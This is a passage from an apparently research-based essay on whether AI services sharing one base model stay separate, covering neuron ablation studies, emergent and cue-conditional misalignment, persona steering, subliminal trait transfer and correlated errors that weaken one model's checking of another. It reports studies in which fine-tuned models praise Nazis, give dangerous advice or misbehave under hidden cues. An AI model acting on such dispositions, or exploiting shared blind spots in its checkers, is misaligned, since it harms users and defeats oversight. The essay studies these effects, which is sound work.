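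The result was clearer in the ablations, where Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Language was the most separate domain. Disabling the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The separation was least certain for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

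One of their examples closely resembles the two kinds of patient. They asked a model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. Without its main language neurons, the model got the physics right in broken English, while removing its main physical-reasoning neurons left its English good but its physics wrong.

Tasks in one domain also tend to share words, which could make their lists of neurons overlap even if they share no reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others, and found a clear grouping only for language. However, a follow-up, *Pre-carved Niches* (2026), reports that tasks already overlapped in one family of models before training had any measurable effect, so some overlap must come from the architecture or the inputs rather than from learning. The ablation results are harder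 to explain this way, because damage can only worsen a model's performance on a task it can already do.

### Why the results differ

The two teams worked with models of very different sizes, and size may matter. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the damage from removing a language's neurons grew from the smallest of the three models to the largest, but the models also came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. Subjects may also separate in a model with 100 billion weights, but nobody can tell from these results.

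They also removed different amounts. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with neuron lists of different lengths, and the divisions became less distinct as the lists grew.

| Neurons on each task's list | Overlap within a domain, as a multiple of overlap across domains | Accuracy loss within a domain, as a multiple of loss across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.3 | 9.0 |
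| Top 1% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The overlaps are for all six models, but the losses are only for Qwen2.5-32B. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2 per cent of neurons, so from the table we would expect fairly weak divisions. But removing the same proportion separated Chinese from English almost perfectly, so the amount removed can't fully explain why their subjects failed to separate.

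The two teams disabled neurons in different ways, which affects the size of the loss but doesn't explain why it is concentrated in one domain. Armstrong and colleagues set the neurons to zero. Han and colleagues gave them the values they would have had on the alternative problem, so that a model adding 86 and 15 had some of its neurons set as if for 86 and 16. This does more harm because it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When Han and colleagues tried zeros on Qwen2.5-32B, the average loss within formal reasoning dropped from 32.9 points to 6.2, but it was still about nine times the loss in other domains, compared with twelve times before.

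A more serious difference is that Armstrong and colleagues chose the neurons that were most active on one subject relative to others, and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer. They accept that a gradient-based method might find neurons that theirs missed.

The choice of domains probably explains most of the remaining disagreement between the two results. A question about drug doses and a question about Roman taxation belong to different subjects, but both require a reader to understand a paragraph, recall some facts and perhaps do arithmetic. Han and colleagues separated those operations, while Armstrong and colleagues compared subjects that each use several of them. The results could both be right, because a model could easily have one set of neurons for arithmetic and another for grammar and use both sets in every subject.

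### Law and medicine

If so, the subjects firms use to divide their products would not match the divisions inside the model. This is an inference, because none of Han and colleagues' 46 tasks was about law or medicine, and Armstrong and colleagues tested both only as parts of larger groups.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, provide the best evidence against it. They scored neurons by activity multiplied by gradient, which avoids the weakness in Armstrong and colleagues' method. They tested seven models on three legal exams (Chinese, American and Swiss), medical questions, school maths, physical common sense and translation. Disabling the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for a task cut the score on that task to nearly zero in most cases, while disabling random neurons usually did little harm.

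Performance on the other tasks mostly held up in three of the models, but performance on nearly every task collapsed in the two Qwen models. Onami and colleagues then removed from each list the neurons that appeared on all seven lists. One model had no such neurons, and another had 2,055 out of 5,570. In all seven models, disabling the remaining neurons on a task's list mostly damaged only that task. The researchers concluded that every model contains neurons specific to particular tasks.

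Some of the scores make this hard to accept as evidence about law. Qwen3-8B got 14.2 per cent on the Swiss exam when intact and 43.6 per cent after losing neurons at random, which is unlikely to have improved its knowledge of Swiss law. One of the Gemma models got less than 1 per cent on the common-sense questions, which have two options each, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. These models were probably failing to give answers in a form that the marking program accepted. That probably also explains the multiple-choice scores near zero after ablation, which are far below what guessing would give, as the product recommender's were after fine-tuning. The neurons on Onami and colleagues' lists may have as much to do with how to answer a particular exam as with the subject it covers.

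The pattern of damage also suggests that the models have no separate part for law. If they had one, removing the neurons found with the Chinese legal exam should also have ruined performance on the American one. Onami and colleagues saw only a weak tendency of this kind, in three models, though the different languages of the exams may have weakened it. The lists of neurons for the legal exams overlapped more with each other than with most other lists, but in four models they also overlapped substantially with the lists for medicine and common sense. Some of these neurons therefore matter for only one legal exam, while others matter for medicine as well as law.

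### Models with experts

Many recent models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that three such models used largely the same experts for every domain. The average overlap between the sets of experts used for different domains was about 0.87, where 1 would mean identical sets.

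Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a division by domain among the neurons inside the experts. They studied six models and five domains: everyday chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. For each domain they listed the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most to the model's computation. Lists from two samples of text in the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for lists from different domains. Most experts contained neurons for several domains, which may be why studies of whole experts had missed the pattern.

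Zhou and colleagues then removed the top 10 per cent of neurons for a domain and tested each model on that domain. Without the code neurons, no model scored above 0.4 per cent on either of two programming tests, and without the maths neurons, none scored much above 1 per cent on school maths. Removing a random 10 per cent of neurons never lowered a score on any test by more than about 16 points.

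The effects for medicine were smaller and less consistent. In five models, accuracy on questions about medical research fell by between 4.8 and 38 points. In the sixth, it rose from 14.6 per cent to as much as 46.4. Before it was damaged, that model answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. Afterwards it mostly answered "yes" or "no", which happened to be right more often.

These figures show that the models need certain neurons for medicine, but a dissociation also requires showing that the models don't need them for other subjects. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed, so a model without its medical neurons might have done just as badly in law. Tanwar and colleagues' study of medical models has the same limit. Zeroing the 1 per cent of neurons that were most active on medical text reduced medical performance by 20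 per cent, and zeroing 5 per cent reduced it by 62.6 per cent, but those neurons may also be very active on all other text.

The form of a question also affected which neurons appeared on Zhou and colleagues' lists. The lists for multiple-choice questions and for free text on the same content shared only about 35 per cent of their neurons, while the lists for two samples in the same form shared more than 60 per cent. Any experiment that uses one exam per subject therefore risks mistaking effects of the exam, such as its question format, for effects of the subject.

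Law and medicine probably don't have their own parts in the way that Chinese and code do, but this is less certain than Armstrong and colleagues' count of zero suggests. Medicine may be an intermediate case. A better test would apply Han and colleagues' method to law, medicine and tax in a large model, use several kinds of question for each subject, and fill in the whole damage matrix.

### Parts that no single neuron reveals

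All these experiments assume that a separate part would be a set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this is too narrow. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a model needs one quantity, *t*, for tax and another, *s*, for scheduling, and stores them in two neurons like this:

*h*₁ = *t* + *s*

*h*₂ = *t* − *s*

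Each neuron depends equally on the tax quantity *t* and the scheduling quantity *s*, so zeroing either neuron damages both functions. But the functions are separate in combinations of the two neurons, because the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 2*t* and the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ is 2*s*. If a researcher sets the sum to zero and leaves the difference unchanged, the neurons become *s* and −*s*, which removes the tax quantity and leaves the scheduling quantity intact.

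Saha and colleagues searched for such combinations at three levels of strictness. At the strictest, they could only sort the neurons into groups. At the next, they could also rotate the space that the neurons' values form, as the sum and difference do here (apart from a change of scale). At the loosest, they could also stretch and skew that space within limits. They tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, trained on simple laboratory tasks such as responding in the opposite direction to a signal and judging which of two signals was stronger. In one type of network, an index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they removed single neurons, 0.37 with rotation and 0.47 with the loosest method.

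They applied the same idea to language models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that grammar and meaning occupied largely separate combinations of neurons. This evidence is weaker because they didn't damage the models. They checked whether sentences close together in the "grammar" part had the same structure, and whether sentences close together in the "meaning" part were paraphrases.

The case against separate parts for separate subjects is therefore incomplete. Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons for biomedicine, but a combination of neurons might still serve it. Their success in reading a question's subject from the neurons' activity makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the combination that reveals the subject might only label it, and the model might answer just as well without it. Testing this would require removing the combination and measuring how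 well the model then answers questions on the subject.

### The services and the parts

The boundary between the tax adviser and the scheduler doesn't follow any of the boundaries inside the model. When a self-employed plumber asks the tax adviser whether he can deduct the whole cost of a van that he also drives at weekends, the model has to understand the message, apply a rule and work out a proportion. When a patient asks the scheduler for any time after the school run but not on the day of her scan, the model has to understand the message, apply the clinic's rules and work out which slots are left. In terms of Han and colleagues' four domains, both requests call for language and formal reasoning, and perhaps a little social reasoning to guess what the customer would settle for.

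A few services match the model's internal divisions more closely. A tool that writes code, or one that translates into Chinese, plausibly has its own neurons. However, a tax-advice tool also uses some of the coding tool's neurons for arithmetic.

Later experiments might still find a tax part and a scheduling part, but two services that run on the same weights would each contain both. Even if a firm fine-tuned a separate copy for each service, the two copies would probably have the same arrangement of parts. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive stages of post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The rankings at neighbouring stages were almost the same, with median correlations of 0.997 and 0.998 in two families of models. The first stage changed the rankings most, but the correlations were still 0.97 and 0.85.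 That training was broad, however, and long training on tax alone might rearrange more.

Even a mixture-of-experts model keeps all its experts available, though a request for a Tuesday appointment leaves most of them idle. If a patient pastes a letter from the tax office into the scheduler, the router can select any expert that the tax adviser would use. The firm could cleanly remove those experts from the scheduler's copy only if scheduling didn't depend on them.

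## Dispositions and errors that copies of one model share

Removing the tax experts from the scheduler's copy might remove some knowledge of tax, but the scheduler's dispositions would probably survive, because a tendency to flatter customers or cut corners isn't tied to any one subject. Experiments with deliberately bad training data show that what a model learns from one subject often affects its answers on others, so a tendency learned from tax questions could also appear in the scheduler.

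### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the tuned models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and answered factual questions falsely in conversations unrelated to code. Such answers are misaligned, meaning they conflict with what a model's developers and users want. Researchers call their spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

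Most answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. One of the eight was how to make a quick buck. A second model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish was not counted.

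Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but had the users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models showed almost no misalignment on the eight questions, so the flawed code can't explain the effect by itself. A careless or malicious programmer would give flawed code to someone who wanted working software without disclosing the flaw, but giving the same code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. Training on the unrequested flaws seems to have changed what sort of writer the model imitates on every subject.

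Training data can have this effect without any harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. When the model was trained on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This rose to more than 60 per cent with the worst errors, though the model lost little of its general ability.

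They then trained the model to state a false outcome for one recent event at a time, across 12 events, and used a probe on its internal activity to measure how strongly it still represented the real outcome as true. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was 0.96 after they excluded one fact that didn't fit the pattern. When the training data instead described a world in which the false outcome made sense, the model became less misaligned for 11 of the 12 events.

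This is a concern for an AI tax adviser, because the law changes every year and each change contradicts what the base model learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't tell such an update from a falsehood. But in their experiments, every outcome that contradicted the model's beliefs was false, so they didn't show that a true one, such as a new tax allowance, would do any harm. Training examples that explain when and why the allowance changed would presumably be safer than examples that only state the new figure.

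### A structure that was there before training

Nadaf tested two explanations of why training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour on other subjects. One is that the model already has a representation of who is speaking, which it uses for every subject, so training on bad code changes the speaker everywhere. The other is that training on code happens to change weights on which unrelated behaviour also depends. If the first is right, researchers should be able to find the representation before any harmful training.

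The search used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion weights that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The model wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The words of the response were identical both times, so the difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. For each pair of prompts, Nadaf calculated

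*d* = average over the response's tokens of (*h*ᵣ − *h*꜀)

where *h*ᵣ and *h*꜀ are the rows of 5,120 numbers that represent a token after the reckless and the careful prompt. A standard calculation then found the four directions that best summarised these differences within one domain. Nadaf repeated this for code, medicine, finance and sport.

The four domains gave similar directions. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, on a scale where 0 means two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 means they span the same space. Four directions chosen at random would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. Nadaf called the shared part a persona core, and checked that it wasn't just a difference in tone by building similar cores for writing style and topic. About 82 per cent of the persona core lay outside the style core, and about 90 per cent outside the topic core.

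Two experiments tested whether the core matters. In the first, Nadaf trained the model on harmful data while removing the persona directions from its internal activity at every step. If the columns of *U* are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, this means replacing *h* with

*h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

which leaves nothing of *h* along any of them. Ordinary training on the data made 27.7 per cent of answers misaligned. With the persona directions removed, none were. With the same number of random directions removed instead, the rate was 27.5 per cent.

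In the second experiment, Nadaf used the original model with no further training and added activity along the persona directions while it answered questions. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and then 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of answers remained coherent. Random vectors of the same size produced no misalignment. A model could therefore behave worse without any harmful training than a model that had received it.

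The random directions are a slightly weak control because the persona directions may carry far more of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf didn't run a comparison that matched them on this. The persona directions also overlap considerably with the direction that marks the model's usual role as an assistant, so removing them might have damaged that role in general. However, the rate was still zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the persona directions at right angles to the assistant direction, which counts against this explanation.

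Before the intervention, the tuned model gave the bad advice it had been trained to give about 90 per cent of the time, and with the persona directions removed it never did. Removing them may have prevented a general disposition to do harm, or it may have left the model unable to play a bad character at all. The two measurements also aren't independent, because both come from the same alignment grade. When a model had already learned to misbehave, removing the directions while it answered cut misalignment by only about a third, so the behaviour may also have other causes.

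These results all come from one model of one size, and Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast with the teaching examples in that model. After training on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the same code with an educational purpose, which is the opposite of the expected result. There was a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step. The experiments are good evidence that this model had a shared structure that could produce misalignment, but much weaker evidence that training engages that structure through inferences about the writer's intentions.

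Bad training of the tax adviser would not alter a scheduler that runs on its own copy of the weights, but both copies share the structure that such training can exploit. Nadaf compared three versions of the model that other researchers had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. Their internal activity had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights. Training on finance also made the model favour bad answers to medical questions. If the firm saves money by using one tuned set of weights for both services, with a different prompt for each, any fault the tax data introduced could also affect the clinic's patients.

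### Dispositions that need a cue

A trained disposition can also stay hidden until a conversation resembles the training data, which would make it specific to a domain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on recipes. A fifth of them were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The tuned model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3 per cent of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

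The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with the code making up 20 per cent of the data. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. Training a misaligned model further on 10,000 harmless examples reduced misalignment much more than mixing the data did, but about 0.4 per cent of its answers under the coding prompt were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without that prompt.

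The teaching examples were also less harmless than they had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that experiment with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions in a classroom setting, with a note that they were for legitimate purposes. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from almost zero to 7.1 per cent. In GPT-4o the rate reached only 0.3 per cent, so the result depends on the model.

Dispositions like these are domain-specific in Carruthers and Samuels's sense, since only certain inputs activate them. But they match a product's domain poorly. The cue may be a formal feature, such as a request for a Python string, that can appear in any subject. The resulting behaviour is also broader than the training. A model that had learned to poison fish stews responded to the narrow cue "fishing" with other kinds of bad answers.

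How strongly a disposition depends on a cue seems to vary with the training mixture. Training on only bad data produced misalignment on unrelated questions, while training on a mix of good and bad data produced misalignment that appeared only with the cue. A business is more likely to have mixed data, since a firm's five thousand tax answers would be mostly sound, with a few bad ones.

A cue of this sort would be present in nearly all of the tax adviser's work, because its system prompt and most of its customers mention tax. A safety test that asked the model general questions with no system prompt could miss the disposition even if customers encountered it every day, so the firm needs to test the adviser with its own system prompt. A scheduler on the same weights might behave well for months, then show the disposition when a patient pasted in a letter from the tax office.

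### Traits in lists of numbers

A disposition can pass from one model to another through training data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this and named it subliminal learning. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, describe it in two stages. First, a teacher model, whose system prompt makes emerald its favourite colour, produces lists of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The preference slightly changes how often it picks some of the numbers. Second, a student model trains on thousands of these lists without the prompt. The student then becomes more likely to answer emerald when asked for its favourite colour.

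The student copies the teacher's traits imprecisely. A teacher that prefers emerald can raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Zhao and Zhong found that in 75 per cent of their 900 comparisons, some other trait, usually a related one, had gained more than the teacher's own.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this should work when teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version of it, let *θ* be the starting weights and *θ* + *d* the teacher's weights after it has acquired the preference, with *d* small. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by

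*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is a small positive number. To see whether this step points the same way as *d*, multiply the two together. The result is *η*|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even when the prompts ask only for numbers. The argument fails for different starting weights, because *d* is then large and *J* isn't the same for both models.

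Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, concluded that shared starting weights are required. They thought the signal travels through accidental quirks of the weights, which only a model with the same quirks could decode. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another, whereas it should have weakened a signal based on real associations, such as one between cats and the number nine.

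In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo varied what the teacher and student models had in common. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained several versions with different random starting weights or different data. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal, then wrote lists of numbers that a student trained on. Control students trained on lists from a model without the preference. The researchers counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and among those runs they measured the gain over the matching control. In the table, "data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo.

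| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: runs that beat every control | Pythia: median gain in those runs | OLMo: runs that beat every control | OLMo: median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

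In Pythia, the median gain was about 44 times as large for pairs that shared a base model as for pairs with different starting weights and a different data order. This ratio understates the difference, because the medians leave out the four-fifths of the unrelated pairs' runs that failed to beat every control.

It isn't necessary, though, because with neither property in common, 5,010 Pythia runs still beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Quirks that only identical models share can't explain these cases. Lists that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, in random order, preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia and at most 36 per cent in OLMo, so some of the signal is evidently simple enough for an unrelated model to learn from.

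The advantage of a common base also depends on the method of training. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than from finished lists, Tang, Anand and Paulo found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Most of their detailed experiments used models with only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language. A preference for bears is also very different from a willingness to deceive customers.

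One service can affect another in this way only if it produces training data for the other, so sharing a base model isn't enough. A firm that is short of real booking conversations could easily have the tax adviser's model write some to train the scheduler. If the adviser had picked up a bad disposition, the conversations might pass it on to the scheduler, and an employee who read every line wouldn't see it because the text would only be about bookings.

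### How often models make the same mistake

Shared errors can arise without bad data. Suppose the tax adviser and a second AI service that checks its work are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. Both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions if their errors were independent, but on 10 per cent if they always failed together, which would make the check worthless. Errors are correlated when models fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

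Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On average, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses, and 60 per cent of the time on the second, compared with 33 per cent.

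On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement and sharing a developer added 6.6, with other features held fixed. Models can share either without sharing a base model, however. Two Llama models from Meta are closer to the case of two services built on one model. One handles text, and the other also handles pictures and appears to build on a related text model. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time.

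But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. Unrelated models may learn from much of the same text and fail on the same hard or badly worded questions. A common base is therefore one of several sources of shared error.

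Newer models from different developers also share many of their errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying passages from financial reports, at least one of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra failed on 43 passages, and both failed on 27 of those (63 per cent). Two Qwen models, both from one developer, shared 64 per cent of their failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A high correlation between the errors of two services built on one model is therefore weak evidence that the shared model caused it, unless services built on different models were tested on the same questions and their errors were less correlated.

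### One service as a check on another

Drexler's case for safety relied on critics that would catch the mistakes of proposers. The arithmetic of such checks is simple. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept as true, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the standard formula for the share that both accept:

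*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In an invented case, the adviser and its checker each accept 20 per cent of false claims.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Adviser's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
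| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open models judging whether statements were true. They used a probe to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For two services that run on identical weights, it would probably be between 0.36 and 1, depending on how much their prompts change their answers.

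In practice, using a different family helped less than the table suggests. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families. With another kind of probe, the small difference was reversed. This can happen when the checker from another family is less accurate. If it accepts 25 per cent of false claims instead of 20, the formula gives an overlap of 9.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.26, and most of the benefit is lost. A firm that switches to a less accurate checker with a different base model may therefore gain almost nothing.

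These were tests of fixed statements. When one model checks answers that another has written, similarity seems to matter more. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and defined the gain from a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose an adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, and its checker passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of every hundred answers, the checker passes 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 84 per cent of the answers it passes are right, a gain of 14 points over the adviser alone. If the checker passes 80 per cent of the wrong answers, the gain drops to about 2 points.

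Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when models checked their own answers, more when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and most when they checked answers from a different family. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Better models were also more likely to approve their own mistakes. The study counted a base model and its further trained version as two families, so its results don't show how well one service's fine-tuned copy of a model would check another's.

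*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. General leniency does not explain the result, because the analysis accounted for some checkers being more lenient overall and some models making more convincing mistakes.

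Changing the reviewer can also help with real documents, though it is hard to tell whether the new reviewer helps because it is different or because it is better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer of this material. A cheap model from a third developer did no better than a review by Opus 4.6.

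A firm can choose its checkers by how they behave instead of by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together, which works better when the replies have a similar structure. Models with dissimilar replies were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When panels of five models decided by majority vote, panels chosen for dissimilarity gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels.

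Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. The firm gives both models a claim and its opposite, in separate conversations. If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one mistake. In text answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted. The rest were consistent mistakes, which the test can't detect. For example, the adviser and its checker might both accept that the plumber can deduct the whole cost of his van and both reject the statement that he can't. Their answers would then be as consistent as correct ones.

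## Ways to make a model narrow in fact

A better checker can catch some of the tax adviser's mistakes, but it doesn't make the adviser any narrower. To narrow the clinic scheduler's actual abilities, a developer would have to build a model that can't give tax advice. Such a model couldn't usefully answer the hearing-aid question under any system prompt, even without a filter. It would also have to remain unable to answer after a little retraining, because an ability that fine-tuning has only hidden can return within a few steps.

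A developer can try to keep one ability and drop the rest, either by training a small model on one subject or by cutting down a general one. Alternatively, the developer can remove a few named subjects and keep the rest, which is what most researchers who worry about dangerous knowledge want. A scheduler needs the first, more drastic approach, because a model without tax law may still know a great deal about other subjects unrelated to scheduling.

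### Training on one subject alone

The simplest plan is to train a new model on text from the service's own domain. The model has no earlier training, so it can't have kept an unwanted ability from it. The plan fails if the domain is too hard to learn from that text alone.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task in which this happens. It uses parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. A small version has nine bits and three switches. Suppose the bits are 101 111 001, and switches A, B and C stand for the first, middle and last three. With only A on, the right answer is the parity of 101, which is 0. With only B or only C on, it is 1. With all three on, the right answer is the parity of all nine bits, which is 0 because they contain six ones. The network has to learn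 from examples which bits belong to which switch.

The main experiment used 64 bits and four switches, each standing for four bits. The composite task, with every switch on, therefore depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically needing fewer than 200 million. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within the two-billion limit.

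Parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than a coin toss, since the last bit can reverse the answer. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already learned the four subtasks can avoid this search by taking the parity of their four answers. In the small example, the answers 0, 1 and 1 contain two ones, so their parity is 0, the same as the parity of all nine bits.

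Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one. They can solve the subtasks in one layer and combine the answers in the next. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task from the mixed data, so combining answers this way can't be the only reason the simpler examples help.

The extra data in this experiment consisted of the components of the composite task. By analogy, a model that gives tax advice might need to learn reading and arithmetic first, but it wouldn't need recipes. Excluding unneeded material is difficult in practice because models learn to read from text that also contains recipes, history and much else.

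Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how often real tasks behave like it. In many domains, narrow data are enough. A self-driving car doesn't have to be trained on a broad collection of text, and a scheduler that accepts only menu choices probably doesn't either. But a scheduler with an open text box has to handle a patient who asks for any time after the school run, and a few thousand booking conversations are unlikely to teach it enough English for that.

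### Cutting down a general model

If only broad training produces the ability, a developer can train broadly and then try to extract the part the domain needs. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns to match a general model's probabilities on text from the chosen domain. Another is pruning, in which the developer deletes parts of the general model and trains the rest a little further.

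To decide which neurons to delete, Michaud and colleagues gave each one a score:

score = | average loss without the neuron − average loss with it |

One study measured the loss only on the task to be kept and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. This would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons.

They tested it on small networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity tasks, each with its own simpler subtasks. To keep one composite task and remove the other, they pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task with 1,000 steps of retraining. A similar amount of retraining often brought back part of the unwanted task too. The result depended on a network's random starting weights, and in some networks the two tasks were separate enough for pruning to remove one of them.

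Nothing in ordinary training favors storing each skill in its own neurons. When two neurons hold *t* + *s* and *t* − *s*, as in the earlier example, deleting whole neurons cannot remove tax without also damaging scheduling.

Michaud and colleagues therefore trained the networks further on the wanted task with a group-sparsity penalty, which encourages a network to use fewer neurons. The training minimised

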